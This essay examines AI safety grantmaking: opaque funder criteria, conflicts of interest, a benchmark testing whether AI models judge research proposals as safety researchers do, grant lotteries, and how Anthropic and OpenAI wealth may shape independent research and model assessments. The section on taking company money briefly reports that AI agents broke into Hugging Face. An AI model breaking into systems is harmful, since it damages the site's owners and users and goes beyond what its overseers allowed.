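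This is a reasonable defence of one grant, since a fund that backs unlikely projects should expect most of them to disappoint. But the same defence could excuse any failure, so it is persuasive only if the fund shows that its successes make up for its failures. *Review of Past Grants* called for a thorough evaluation of seven years of grants, which would have provided that evidence.

Whether judgement-based funding in AI safety picks good research is mostly unmeasured. Nobody appears to have published an evaluation in 2025 or 2026 that followed up all the choices of a group of regrantors. Manifund's public record includes reasons for each grant and often progress updates, so an outsider could at least count how many recipients finished what they proposed. Funders' stories about Timaeus, Apollo Research and MATS can't substitute for this kind of follow-up, because funders choose them after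 the fact.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund adjusts its Speculators' budgets afterwards, usually within months, based on a later panel's opinion rather than on what the research achieved.

### Criteria that funders never wrote down

Rejected applicants often can't find out what a funder was looking for. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, asked several of the main AI safety funders for money before it had to stop work in 2025. The refusals contained no scores or targets. The group's staff did not know whether the funders wanted more meetings with officials, more press coverage or changes to more bills, or how much would have been enough.

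Public funders of services for homeless people in the United States publish a list of criteria with a number of points for each. In one such scheme, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many homes as it had promised and up to three for getting its clients health insurance. Independent judges scored the criteria that couldn't be counted, and the results were public. Critics of AI safety funders want a similar system, in which grantmakers could overrule the points if they explained why. They argue that without written criteria, grantmakers drift towards funding what feels familiar, which for former researchers is usually more research.

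Some grantmakers reply that applicants would try to maximise their points. A group that earned points for meetings could arrange hundreds of useless meetings. The critics would also score the quality of the meetings, which helps but brings back some of the judgement that the points were meant to replace. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once suggested comparing all projects by "micro-dooms", the number of millionths each would take off the probability of catastrophe. The manager later concluded that such estimates were too hard to make well, and that funders mostly have to rely on qualitative judgement.

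Some of these critics have lost money because of the decisions they criticise, but they have a point about advocacy and training, where a funder can say in advance what would count as a good year. A points system suits exploratory research less well because it would reward what an applicant can document and ignore the soft information that is the main reason to rely on a well-placed individual.

A funder can also publish criteria without scoring applications by them. It can state which subjects it will not consider, what it would need to see from a beginner and why it usually refuses applications. Writing this down once is one of the easiest remedies available, and could save hundreds of people from hopeless applications. Coefficient Giving published a list of considerations for its AI governance grants, including an applicant's track record and strategic judgement, but said it would weigh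 them holistically. Applicants can use a list like that to decide what to write about, but not whether to apply.

### When the judge knows the applicant

Early grants in AI safety relied heavily on personal recommendations. In *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 Grant Decisions* (2019), the managers gave as one reason for a grant that several people they trusted had recommended the researcher, and as one reason for another that a trusted academic had a good impression. An evaluator in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2021 round noticed that reputations and relationships within effective altruism strongly influenced the fund's decisions, although the fund has no formal connection with the movement.

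When funders know the applicants, their grants can look to an outsider like friends funding friends. Excluding anyone who knows the applicant would avoid that impression, but it would also exclude the people who know most. Danielle Li measured the effects of reviewers' knowledge and bias at the National Institutes of Health in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017). Reviewers were better at telling good from bad proposals in their own area, but they were also biased in favour of that area. Their knowledge improved decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them, so admitting only impartial reviewers might have made the decisions worse.

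Those reviewers sat on large panels with formal rules, and were biased towards people working on related subjects. AI safety is a much smaller field, where an evaluator and an applicant may share an office or a house. Evaluators may also raise money from the same donors as the projects they evaluate. Oliver Habryka, for example, runs Lightcone Commons, is one of its evaluators and leads a charity that takes donations. These ties can distort decisions even when everyone is honest, because most people think well of their friends' work.

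Disclosure lets an evaluator keep using private knowledge while giving others a chance to discount it. In November 2026, one Lightcone Commons evaluator published an account of what they had funded and why, and disclosed the commission they earn. Most foundations reveal less. But disclosure works only if somebody reads it and can act on it. A donor can stop following an evaluator who keeps recommending friends, but a rejected applicant usually can't do anything and may not even know which evaluator's opinion was decisive.

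Evaluators are reluctant to publish doubts about a named person, so they mostly give public reasons for the grants they made. A funder could publish aggregate figures instead, such as the share of its money that went to people the evaluator already knew. If first-time applicants with no connection to the evaluators had to meet a much higher standard, their funded projects should turn out better on average than those of the evaluators' acquaintances, but nobody has published the figures needed to check this.

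Applicants whom no evaluator knows can lose out even when evaluators don't favour their friends. Scott Alexander wrote in *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024) that he sometimes could not find the right person to confirm that an applicant was genuine. A mutual acquaintance could have done this with one email. Alexander also passed over several AI alignment projects because he could not fully evaluate them.

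### Several judges, or one opinion repeated?

Adding more evaluators is the natural way to limit both bias and ignorance. If each evaluator picks the better of two projects 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three would be right 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of fifteen, the number at Lightcone Commons, would be right 79 per cent of the time. If fourteen of the fifteen copy the first, the decision looks unanimous but is still right only 60 per cent of the time.

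Evaluators do sometimes copy other people's judgements. One evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund told a rejected policy group that they were not a Washington insider and had relied mainly on what people in Washington told them. That was sensible, since the alternative was to guess. But if several evaluators consult the same two or three people, a donor may mistake their recommendations for separate evidence. Evaluators could reduce this risk by recording their scores before they discuss an application and by noting whose advice they took.

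Under the S-process and at Lightcone Commons, one enthusiastic evaluator is enough for an applicant to be funded, so having many evaluators helps because they overlook different people. Fifteen evaluators with the same friends and the same reading would overlook mostly the same people, so a funder should care more about how different its evaluators are than about how many it has.

Extra layers of review can also do damage, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund found in 2026. Ethan Ashkie, chief executive of the company that runs the fund's rounds, admitted in September that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions", according to Manifund. The process also left some recommended projects without their money. The company does not want to support work likely to inflame public debate or people who spread messages advocating violence.

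A funder is entitled to such limits, and a good recommendation takes the risk of harm into account. But neither evaluators nor applicants could tell in advance how the company would apply the limits. The company responded by consulting a panel of outside organisations, and then had to correct the claim in earlier messages that the panel could approve or veto grants.

Only four of the panel's nine members are public. One is the Center for AI Safety, which the fund's 2025 calculation listed for extra money. The panel's advice is not binding, but an organisation that seeks money from a fund has an interest in who else gets it. The fund could fix most of this by naming all nine members and publishing its limits before the next round opens.

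The fund also predicted its own grantmaking poorly. It had expected to give $2 million to $4 million through a track for projects concerned with freedom, but evaluators recommended $31 million, more than in any other part of the round. This may have been a good use of the money, but anyone who used the estimate to decide whether to apply would have badly underestimated their chances.

### Can AI judge proposals cheaply?

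If AI models could judge research as well as experienced people do, a funder could afford to study a $5,000 proposal as carefully as a $5 million one. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how close models are to this in AI safety. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 research proposals answering 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that an AI system's testers have not thought of. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5.

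Four researchers scored each proposal alone. Each then discussed disagreements with one other researcher and revised their scores. For the test, Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs of proposals where one researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs. A model then had to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred in each pair.

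The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. The other 18 models scored so close to 50 per cent, the result expected from chance, that they may have been guessing. Fable 5's result may also be partly luck. If 19 models each guessed at random on 92 unrelated pairs, there would be a roughly even chance of at least one scoring about 60 per cent. However, Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it had more time to reason, and by a similar amount in a second version of the test, which is some evidence of real skill.

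General ability evidently did not help models much in picking the proposals that safety researchers thought best. Baig and colleagues report that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. Swapping the order of the two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. When both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on those pairs by 17 points, but there were only 18 of them.

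The comparison with people, 60 against 77 per cent, is also less straightforward than it looks. A reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had been able to discuss their opinions while the models had not. The reply conceded that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Neither the researchers nor the models had much chance to form a considered opinion. Another reader worked out that each researcher spent only about ten minutes on a proposal, including the discussion, and noted that the models could not search the web.

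The most useful result for funders may be how little the researchers agreed. Before the discussions, they agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time. Afterwards they agreed 49 per cent of the time across all levels of confidence, so talking did not bring them closer to people outside their own pair. The discussions did seem to help them recognise when they had good reasons, because agreement rose to 68 per cent where a researcher felt strongly confident, though this was the case in fewer than one in five comparisons.

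Low agreement doesn't mean that nobody knows anything. Suppose one proposal really is better, each researcher identifies it with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Working backwards from the measured agreement gives a rough idea of how often each researcher was right:

| Comparisons | Agreement | Implied accuracy of each researcher |
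|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 62% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% | 80% |
| The 92 pairs in the final test | 77% | 87% |

These accuracies are overestimates if researchers share the same fashions, because they would then often agree on wrong judgements. The first is also very uncertain, since agreement of 53 per cent is hard to distinguish from chance.

A deeper limitation of the test is that researchers share fashions, and it measures only whether a model agrees with them. Nobody has carried out the 135 proposals to find out which were good. A funder could use a model that passed to do some of the first reading, but the model would probably overlook the same outsiders as the people it learned to imitate, and do so faster and more consistently.

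A grantmaker also has to judge applicants' ability, honesty and need for money, which *TASTE* doesn't test because the same AI model wrote all the proposals. Real applications vary much more in quality than these proposals. A model that can't choose between two competent plans may still be good at identifying the half of a large pile that has no chance, but *TASTE* provides no evidence about that.

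*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. It also cites broader analyses that rated AI's taste in experiments above a baseline set by human experts. A funder could therefore already use a model to find flaws in an applicant's methods, which would be valuable to a researcher with no colleagues to ask.

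*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals written by six AI models with papers that researchers in the same fields went on to publish. Experts who did not know which were which found the AI proposals closest to the human work in presentation and furthest behind in how likely they were to succeed. The AI ideas that no human paper shared did worst. This makes it harder for a hurried grantmaker to judge proposals, since applicants can now use AI to make a weak idea look like a good one.

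Tests against real outcomes are rarer. *TastyBench* asked models to rank 38 papers on training language models by how quickly they would attract citations, and models from late 2025 did poorly. Citations are a flawed measure of value, especially in safety research, but they don't depend on the test designers' opinions.

Forecasting may be a more promising use of AI. AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published on Astral Codex Ten in November 2026. But grantmakers need answers to conditional questions, such as how likely a researcher is to finish a study with a grant and without one. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions, and it is now testing newer systems. A funder could start by getting a forecast of each project's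 concrete results, from a model or a member of staff, and checking it a year later. This would give the funder a record of its own accuracy, which AI safety funders now lack.

### Drawing lots among near-equals

If experts can't reliably rank good proposals, a funder might as well choose among them at random, and a few science funders do. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a draw since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which are worth NZ$150,000 each. Reviewers check only that a proposal is workable and could transform its field, and every proposal that passes goes into the draw. The Swiss National Science Foundation can draw lots when its panels can't separate proposals near the funding line, and the British Academy began using a draw for its small grants in 2022.

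*The Acceptability of Using a Lottery to Allocate Research Funding* (Liu and colleagues, 2020) surveyed applicants for Explorer Grants, which are allocated by lottery. Of those who answered, 63 per cent approved of using a lottery for these grants and 25 per cent did not. Only about 40 per cent wanted lotteries for other kinds of grant. Most applicants did not reply, and people who dislike lotteries may never have applied.

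Whether choosing by lottery is better than another hour of study depends on how much the projects differ in value. Suppose two projects cost the same, but one would do $50,000 worth of good and the other $40,000. Choosing by coin toss yields $45,000 on average. A quick judgement that is right 62 per cent of the time yields $46,200, and a careful one that is right 80 per cent of the time yields $48,000. The careful judgement adds $1,800 over the quick one, so it is not worth making if it costs $3,000. If the projects were worth $60,000 and $20,000, it would add $7,200, well over its cost.

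A lottery therefore makes most sense for small grants near the funding line, after somebody has removed the weak and dangerous proposals. It gives a well-connected applicant no advantage over a stranger once both have passed that first check. Because only chance separates the winners from the losers, a funder that followed up both groups could learn what its grants achieve.

If passing the first check is enough to enter a draw, people have less reason to improve a decent proposal and more reason to submit several. A draw also ignores any good private reasons an evaluator has for thinking that one of the near-equal applicants is exceptional. A funder could let each evaluator choose a few proposals to fund without a draw, with a written reason for each. Researchers in *TASTE* were strongly confident in fewer than a fifth of their comparisons, so a few such choices might cover most of the cases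 in which an evaluator's opinion is better than chance.

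## Can research stay independent when AI wealth pays for it?

Even a grantmaker with excellent judgement may be giving away money that came from the companies the research examines. The sums could soon become much larger. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, and its founders and many of its staff have promised large parts of their shares to charity.

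### How AI wealth reaches researchers

AI companies pay for some outside research directly, but the sums are small for businesses of their size. Their association, the Frontier Model Forum, started the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with a little over $10 million. According to Manifund, the fund gave out most of that in 2024 and 2025 and appears to be winding down. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business have joined OpenAI and several charities in backing the British government's Alignment Project. Nvidia made the largest offer in October 2026, promising computing that it values at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

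The OpenAI Foundation could give far more, because it owns about a quarter of OpenAI. By late September 2026 it had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes, including medical research, but had paid out only about $200 million. It counts approved agreements towards its goal of giving $1 billion in a year, whether or not it has paid the money.

Some of the field's longest-standing donors also own or have owned AI shares. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in May 2021, according to the 2026 essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Dustin Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit personally.

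Anthropic's own promises are much larger. The founders' figure below comes from KSL and uses the listing price of $83 a share. The other figures come from UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises a TechCrunch article and uses a price of about $95.

| Source | Amount promised | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven founders | $112 billion, 80 per cent of their shares | The pledge names no recipients |
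| Anthropic's staff | About $23 billion | Many can't give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching of staff gifts | About $53 billion | The company has reserved more than 550 million shares |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $80 billion, 5 per cent of the company | The fund has committed $200 million to study AI's effects on workers |

These promises total about $268 billion, although the staff figure may include some of the founders' shares. Charities appear to have received very little of it so far. Anthropic gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco, but separately from the fund.

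The Public Benefit Fund is effectively company money. Anthropic wholly owns it and bars it from making political donations or lobbying, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*.

The staff pledges are different because thousands of people will choose where they go. Anthropic adds three shares for each one a long-serving employee gives, and one for each one a newer employee gives. If donors also choose where the match goes, each of the company's 5,300 employees will direct an average of about $14 million. A researcher whom one donor dislikes can therefore try many others, but they all have the same employer and probably share many opinions.

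### Forty billion dollars a year

Before the listing, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in an interview that AI wealth could add "$40-ish billion dollars a year" to American philanthropy (*Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith, 2026). He drew on a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who had estimated that listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors spent 10 per cent of that each year, they would give $37 billion.

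The projection covers every cause, from malaria to animal welfare. Even five per cent of it, about $1.85 billion a year, would equal everything AI safety's main funders expected to give in 2026.

The weakest assumption is how quickly donors will give the money away. American law requires private foundations to pay out only about 5 per cent of their assets a year, and that rate would halve the total. Many donors will use donor-advised funds, which give an immediate tax deduction and let the money sit for years. Berger also said that Coefficient had "basically no idea" how much of the money it would handle, because the individual donors have not yet decided.

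### Do funders get the findings they want?

Medicine has the best evidence on whether funding affects findings, because drug companies have paid for trials of their own products for decades. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to find that the product worked and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64 per cent of sponsored ones would.

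The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. Lundh and colleagues suspect that much of the sponsors' influence comes through choices that standard checks miss, such as what to compare a drug with and which results to publish.

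Heres and colleagues (2006) found that, among trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with each other, nine in ten of those funded by a drug's maker favoured that maker's drug. Trials of the same two drugs could reach opposite results depending on which maker paid. Some of the wider difference may be innocent, since a company has good reason to test products that already look promising.

An AI company could make similar choices when it pays for a test of its own model. It might supply a version with extra safeguards, allow only a week for testing, or leave the model's weakest area out of the agreed scope. The report could then mislead readers even if every sentence in it were accurate.

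Research on AI has no comparable review. The nearest well-known study, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), found that more than half of the AI professors it examined at four leading universities had received money from large technology companies. It did not test whether the money changed their conclusions.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, offers some reassurance. It gets most of its money from Tallinn, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7, although it ranks Anthropic first among the companies it rates, which might look like favouritism. The essay gets some other figures wrong, and a single organisation isn't enough to show how most behave.

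The medical evidence applies best where the payer has a stake in a particular result. A donor with Anthropic shares has little reason to care how an abstract study of neural networks turns out, but does have a stake in an assessment of Anthropic's next model. If a damaging report took 1 per cent off the share price, the founders' pledge would lose about $1.1 billion, more than Coefficient expects to give to the whole field in 2026. Charities hoping for that money would have a reason to prefer that the report not be published.

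### Unwelcome questions

A funder can also shape what people learn without influencing any results, by paying for some questions and ignoring others. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies, mainly about health, and found that companies favoured topics connected with products they could sell. This bias is hard to see because every published study may be sound.

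Around the time the Frontier Model Forum's fund began, the ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* argued that companies preferred topics that suited their strengths, such as testing large models for dangerous abilities. It listed alignment theory and the study of small models among the subjects companies neglected. The ARM Fund had an interest in that conclusion because it was raising money for independent researchers.

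Later evidence partly supports it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. But the companies' papers show what they choose to study themselves, which may differ from what their staff would fund elsewhere.

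Critics expect the staff's money to follow the same pattern. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) suggests that little of it will reach groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. Coefficient may instead think that such campaigns do little good. Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, which still reported the accusation.

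A research agenda can become skewed without anyone giving orders. People who choose to work at an AI company probably believe that careful companies can build advanced AI safely, so they can sincerely prefer research that helps companies do so. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient's predecessor, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job had influenced Coefficient's grants, but criticized the lack of safeguards against such influence.

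Tallinn invested in Anthropic but still lists speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches among his funding priorities. He and Moskovitz both give through Lightcone Commons, whose evaluators include two of the best-known opponents of building superhuman AI. An investor with other interests may find it easier to fund criticism than an employee who would have to explain it to colleagues.

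New money can also increase critics' funding while reducing their share of the total. Suppose donors give $50 million to research that companies find useful and $50 million to research that they don't. New donors then add $400 million, 90 per cent of it for the first kind. Funding for the second kind rises to $90 million, but its share falls from 50 per cent to 18. That is an improvement if both kinds can grow without competing for researchers. It may not be if they recruit from the same few hundred experienced people, because the better-funded side can offer higher salaries.

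Research that companies want is also more likely to happen without a donor. The founder of Coordinal Research, a small independent group, said in May 2026 that AI companies had released features similar to the group's safety tools. This suggests that a donor who only wants to increase the total amount of safety research should favor work that no company would pay for.

Political groups face the opposite danger, too much money from one source. In *The Flood*, Leicht writes that Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations and that most think alike. If newly rich AI staff all give to those few, opponents can dismiss the groups' arguments as the wishes of an industry faction. Leicht wants donors to support a wider range of groups before the money arrives.

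### If AI shares crash

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) of Manifund reports asking several people who know the field how likely leading AI companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One had asked Claude, which gave 10 per cent, but would personally have guessed higher. Another suggested a proper AI forecast. These are not careful estimates, but a fall on that scale is not far-fetched. Nvidia's share price roughly halved in 2022, when the AI industry was not in particular trouble.

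Chen suspects that AI safety funding is heavily exposed to the AI industry's fortunes, because Tallinn, Moskovitz, AI companies' staff and the OpenAI Foundation all have much of their wealth tied to AI. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies now depends on those companies' share prices.

How much a crash would matter depends on its cause. If prices fell because AI had stopped improving, some of the dangers would lessen too, and one of Chen's commenters thought safety funding would then be worth much less. But Chen points out that a government might shut down one company in favour of another's AI. A serious accident could also cause a crash. In either case, research would be needed as much as before, or more, with far less money to pay for it.

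A fund's expected loss can understate what its grantees would face in a crash. With a 10 per cent chance of an 80 per cent fall, a fund entirely in AI shares would expect to lose 8 per cent. But if the fall happened, a fund that had $1 billion and gave $100 million a year would be left with $200 million, enough for two years of grants. If it had moved $300 million into cash beforehand, it would have $440 million, enough for more than four years.

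A nonprofit's own savings can serve the same purpose, though an individual living on a six-month grant has no such reserve. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Redwood Research reported $10 million in revenue for 2023 and only $22,060 for 2024, but it spent $2.9 million in 2024 and still had $6.5 million in assets. A charity may record several years of a large grant at once, so the drop in revenue doesn't prove that donors had lost interest.

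The collapse of FTX was worse than an ordinary crash because its administrators also tried to recover money already given. Manifund, one of the defendants, traces its origin to a $500,000 FTX Future Fund grant in 2022, and FTX now demands at least $1,508,000 from it and a related company, according to Protos' *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M*. Jeff Kaufman, a biosecurity researcher who has written about the coming donations, told Transformer that grantees could keep gifts from honestly earned Anthropic shares even if the industry collapsed. They would still have to worry about getting their next grant.

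### The case for taking the money

AI companies have resources that independent researchers can't easily get elsewhere, especially unreleased models and the people who built them. Researchers who refuse all contact with the companies can study only what the public can use, often months after a company has begun using a stronger model itself. Few charities can match the companies' computing power either.

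Gifts of computing can also benefit the donor's business, though. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Lori Huang had donated $108.3 million of computing to universities and nonprofits by mid-May 2026, according to Observer. They bought it from CoreWeave, a company that Nvidia partly owns and supplies with chips, so some of the money went back to Nvidia. The recipients still got computing they could not otherwise have afforded.

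Refusing money may also mean that nobody does the work. In July 2026, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to analyse the breach. One was Redwood, which had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. Berger told Smith that groups like Redwood "clearly would not exist" without charity, and that government institutes have had trouble keeping staff. Berger runs Coefficient and so has an interest in the argument, but it is hard to name another funder that would have given that much.

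Whether tainted money is worth taking depends on how often it misleads and how much harm that does. Suppose AI wealth would pay for ten studies, and money from other sources for only three, all of them sound. A sound study does one unit of good, and a misleading one does c units of harm. If a share q of the ten studies misleads people, taking the money does more good than refusing it when

10(1 − q) − 10qc > 3, or q < 0.7/(1 + c)

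| Harm done by a misleading study, compared with the good done by a sound one | Largest share of misleading studies that is still worth accepting |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Equal | 35% |
| Five times as much | 12% |

In the earlier medical illustration, sponsorship added 13 or 14 favourable results per 100 studies. If bias explained all of them, and AI research were no more biased, the money would be well worth taking for exploratory work, where other researchers can correct mistakes. It would not be worth taking for tests that determine whether a company may release a dangerous model, because a false all-clear could do far more harm than a sound report does good. The study numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the questions that nobody asks, but the comparison is a reason to have stricter rules for assessors than for other researchers.

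Donors can reduce several of the dangers by committing money early. If they sell their shares, give the cash to a fund with its own decision-makers and promise grants for several years, a crash in the share price can't shrink the money and an annoyed donor can't withdraw it. The donor still chooses the decision-makers, so the agenda may remain skewed. Donors also give up any later rise in the shares' value, which many of Anthropic's staff expect.

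### What the safeguards leave open

Funders and assessors have adopted several different protections:

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees | Those donors can't reward or punish its choices | Other donors may own AI shares |
| Coefficient gives away shares from its own AI and biosecurity investments | Its policy grants can't raise the value of its own holdings | Its donors may own AI shares |
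| METR's staff work inside Anthropic and publish their own reports | Anthropic can't veto a report | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Four outside groups assess OpenAI and publish independently | OpenAI doesn't write the conclusions | OpenAI helps set the scope, and can redact confidential information and request delays |

Astralis has the strictest rule on donors. As Manifund describes it, the rule covers AI companies and their employees but not investors. Astralis therefore can't accept the staff pledges, but an investor whose fortune would halve in an AI crash could still give. Astralis also refuses money from governments and political parties active in AI policy, and no single donor dominates its pool. Its rule doesn't stop grantees from taking AI companies' money elsewhere.

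Coefficient's rule, announced in October 2026, covers only its own investments and does nothing about a donor who has most of their wealth in Anthropic. The shares go to the Against Malaria Foundation, which has no part in AI policy but which Coefficient already supports. If a $50 million gift of shares allowed Coefficient to give the charity $50 million less in cash, Coefficient would still gain from the investment. It could avoid this by setting its cash grants without regard to the shares.

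For evaluators, the right to publish matters more than the donor's identity. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners work for a regulator and have a legal right to be there, but no law requires Anthropic to let METR in. METR could therefore lose its access after a harsh report, even though Anthropic can't suppress the report. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

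OpenAI set out its terms for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). A delay can matter as much as a redaction, because a report that appears a month after a model's release can't affect the decision to release it. Having several assessors helps, since a company would find it awkward to dismiss all four. But if each has a different scope, a danger may fall outside all four scopes.

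The four groups are funded differently. METR and Transluce are nonprofits that depend on donations, and METR's donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts. METR's practice is to refuse payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Apollo has received grants from several AI safety funders. Goodfire is a venture-backed company, and Anthropic joined its $50 million funding round in 2025, so one of OpenAI's assessors has OpenAI's main rival as a shareholder. Each report would be easier to judge if it listed any fees, credits and shares that connect the assessor with an AI company.

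Even a ban on financial ties between an AI company and its reviewers may miss the largest one, donations from the company's employees. Transformer reports that the safety policy Anthropic published in February 2026 recommends outside reviews by bodies with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has noted that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do those reviews. A nonprofit that relied on gifts from people whose wealth was almost entirely in Anthropic shares might meet the policy's standard, even though one that owned a single share presumably would not.

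## Which funders could fill the gap?

A researcher who won't take money from AI companies or their staff can still apply to foundations, pooled funds and governments. The main programmes' rules on eligibility and grant size matter as much as their budgets, because even a large fund can't help someone it can't legally pay or who needs much less than its smallest grant.

### Public money usually needs an employer

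The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. The 60 projects share about £27 million, an average of around £450,000 each.

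OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that, enough for about 12 average projects. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the selection and only pays for more of the projects that experts had already vetted. The institute runs the selection, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also lets each funder score applications by its own criteria. A company could therefore steer its own share, though nothing suggests that OpenAI has done so.

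Shortlisted applicants spend three or four weeks improving their plans with a member of the institute's staff, called a Research Sponsor. The institute keeps the sponsor off the panel that assesses the final application, to avoid what it calls "advocacy bias". This protects against favouritism, but the person who has worked most closely with the applicant has no vote.

The lead applicant to the Alignment Project must have an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant, so most doctoral students can't lead a project. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), independent researchers can apply, and the institute usually pairs them with an organisation that can receive the money. Few public programmes offer this help. But people changing careers are less likely to be funded if they can't show finished work in the field.

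The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee reports on agreed milestones. A university can wait for its money, but a researcher without savings needs a host that will pay a salary in the meantime. If a project can't be completed, the funders may ask for part of the money back unless there is a good reason.

When ministers announced the grants in February 2026, they said a second round would open that summer (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, so researchers can't count on another round. The institute still expected to offer other academic grants.

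AI Forge is a joint American programme of the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the military's research agency. They expect to invite proposals about every six months. DARPA's *AI Forge* describes a forum of companies, universities and government agencies that will choose and manage university research on problems important to national security.

AI Forge's entry rules are much narrower than Britain's. *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, which runs the programme's online platform, says each university may submit one proposal per cycle. If a university submits several, the organisers evaluate only the first that meets the requirements. The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident, and awards last 12 months. An independent researcher could take part only by working for a university team, for example as a consultant.

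### Founders, individuals and company money

Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for founders, has no such employment rule. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, someone without a legal entity can receive $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea and build a team over 9 to 18 months. Funding in later stages ranges from $2 million to $20 million, then from $20 million to over $200 million. Coefficient Giving doesn't promise to answer every submission.

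Tailwind wants to fund people who will start organisations, which is an obstacle for a lone researcher. This gives someone who needs $80,000 for a study a reason to add two hires and call the project a new institute. If the study needed only one person, the extra $120,000 would be wasted, and the field would have another small organisation to manage.

Coefficient Giving used to be more flexible. Its call for technical research that closed in April 2025 offered about $40 million for everything from a quick payment for access to AI models to founding a new research group. According to its September update, most of the grants above $20 million it has made for AI safety and biosecurity date from 2026.

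Coefficient Giving has also become faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to set up an institute. A large foundation can evidently decide quickly when the grant is large enough to justify the attention.

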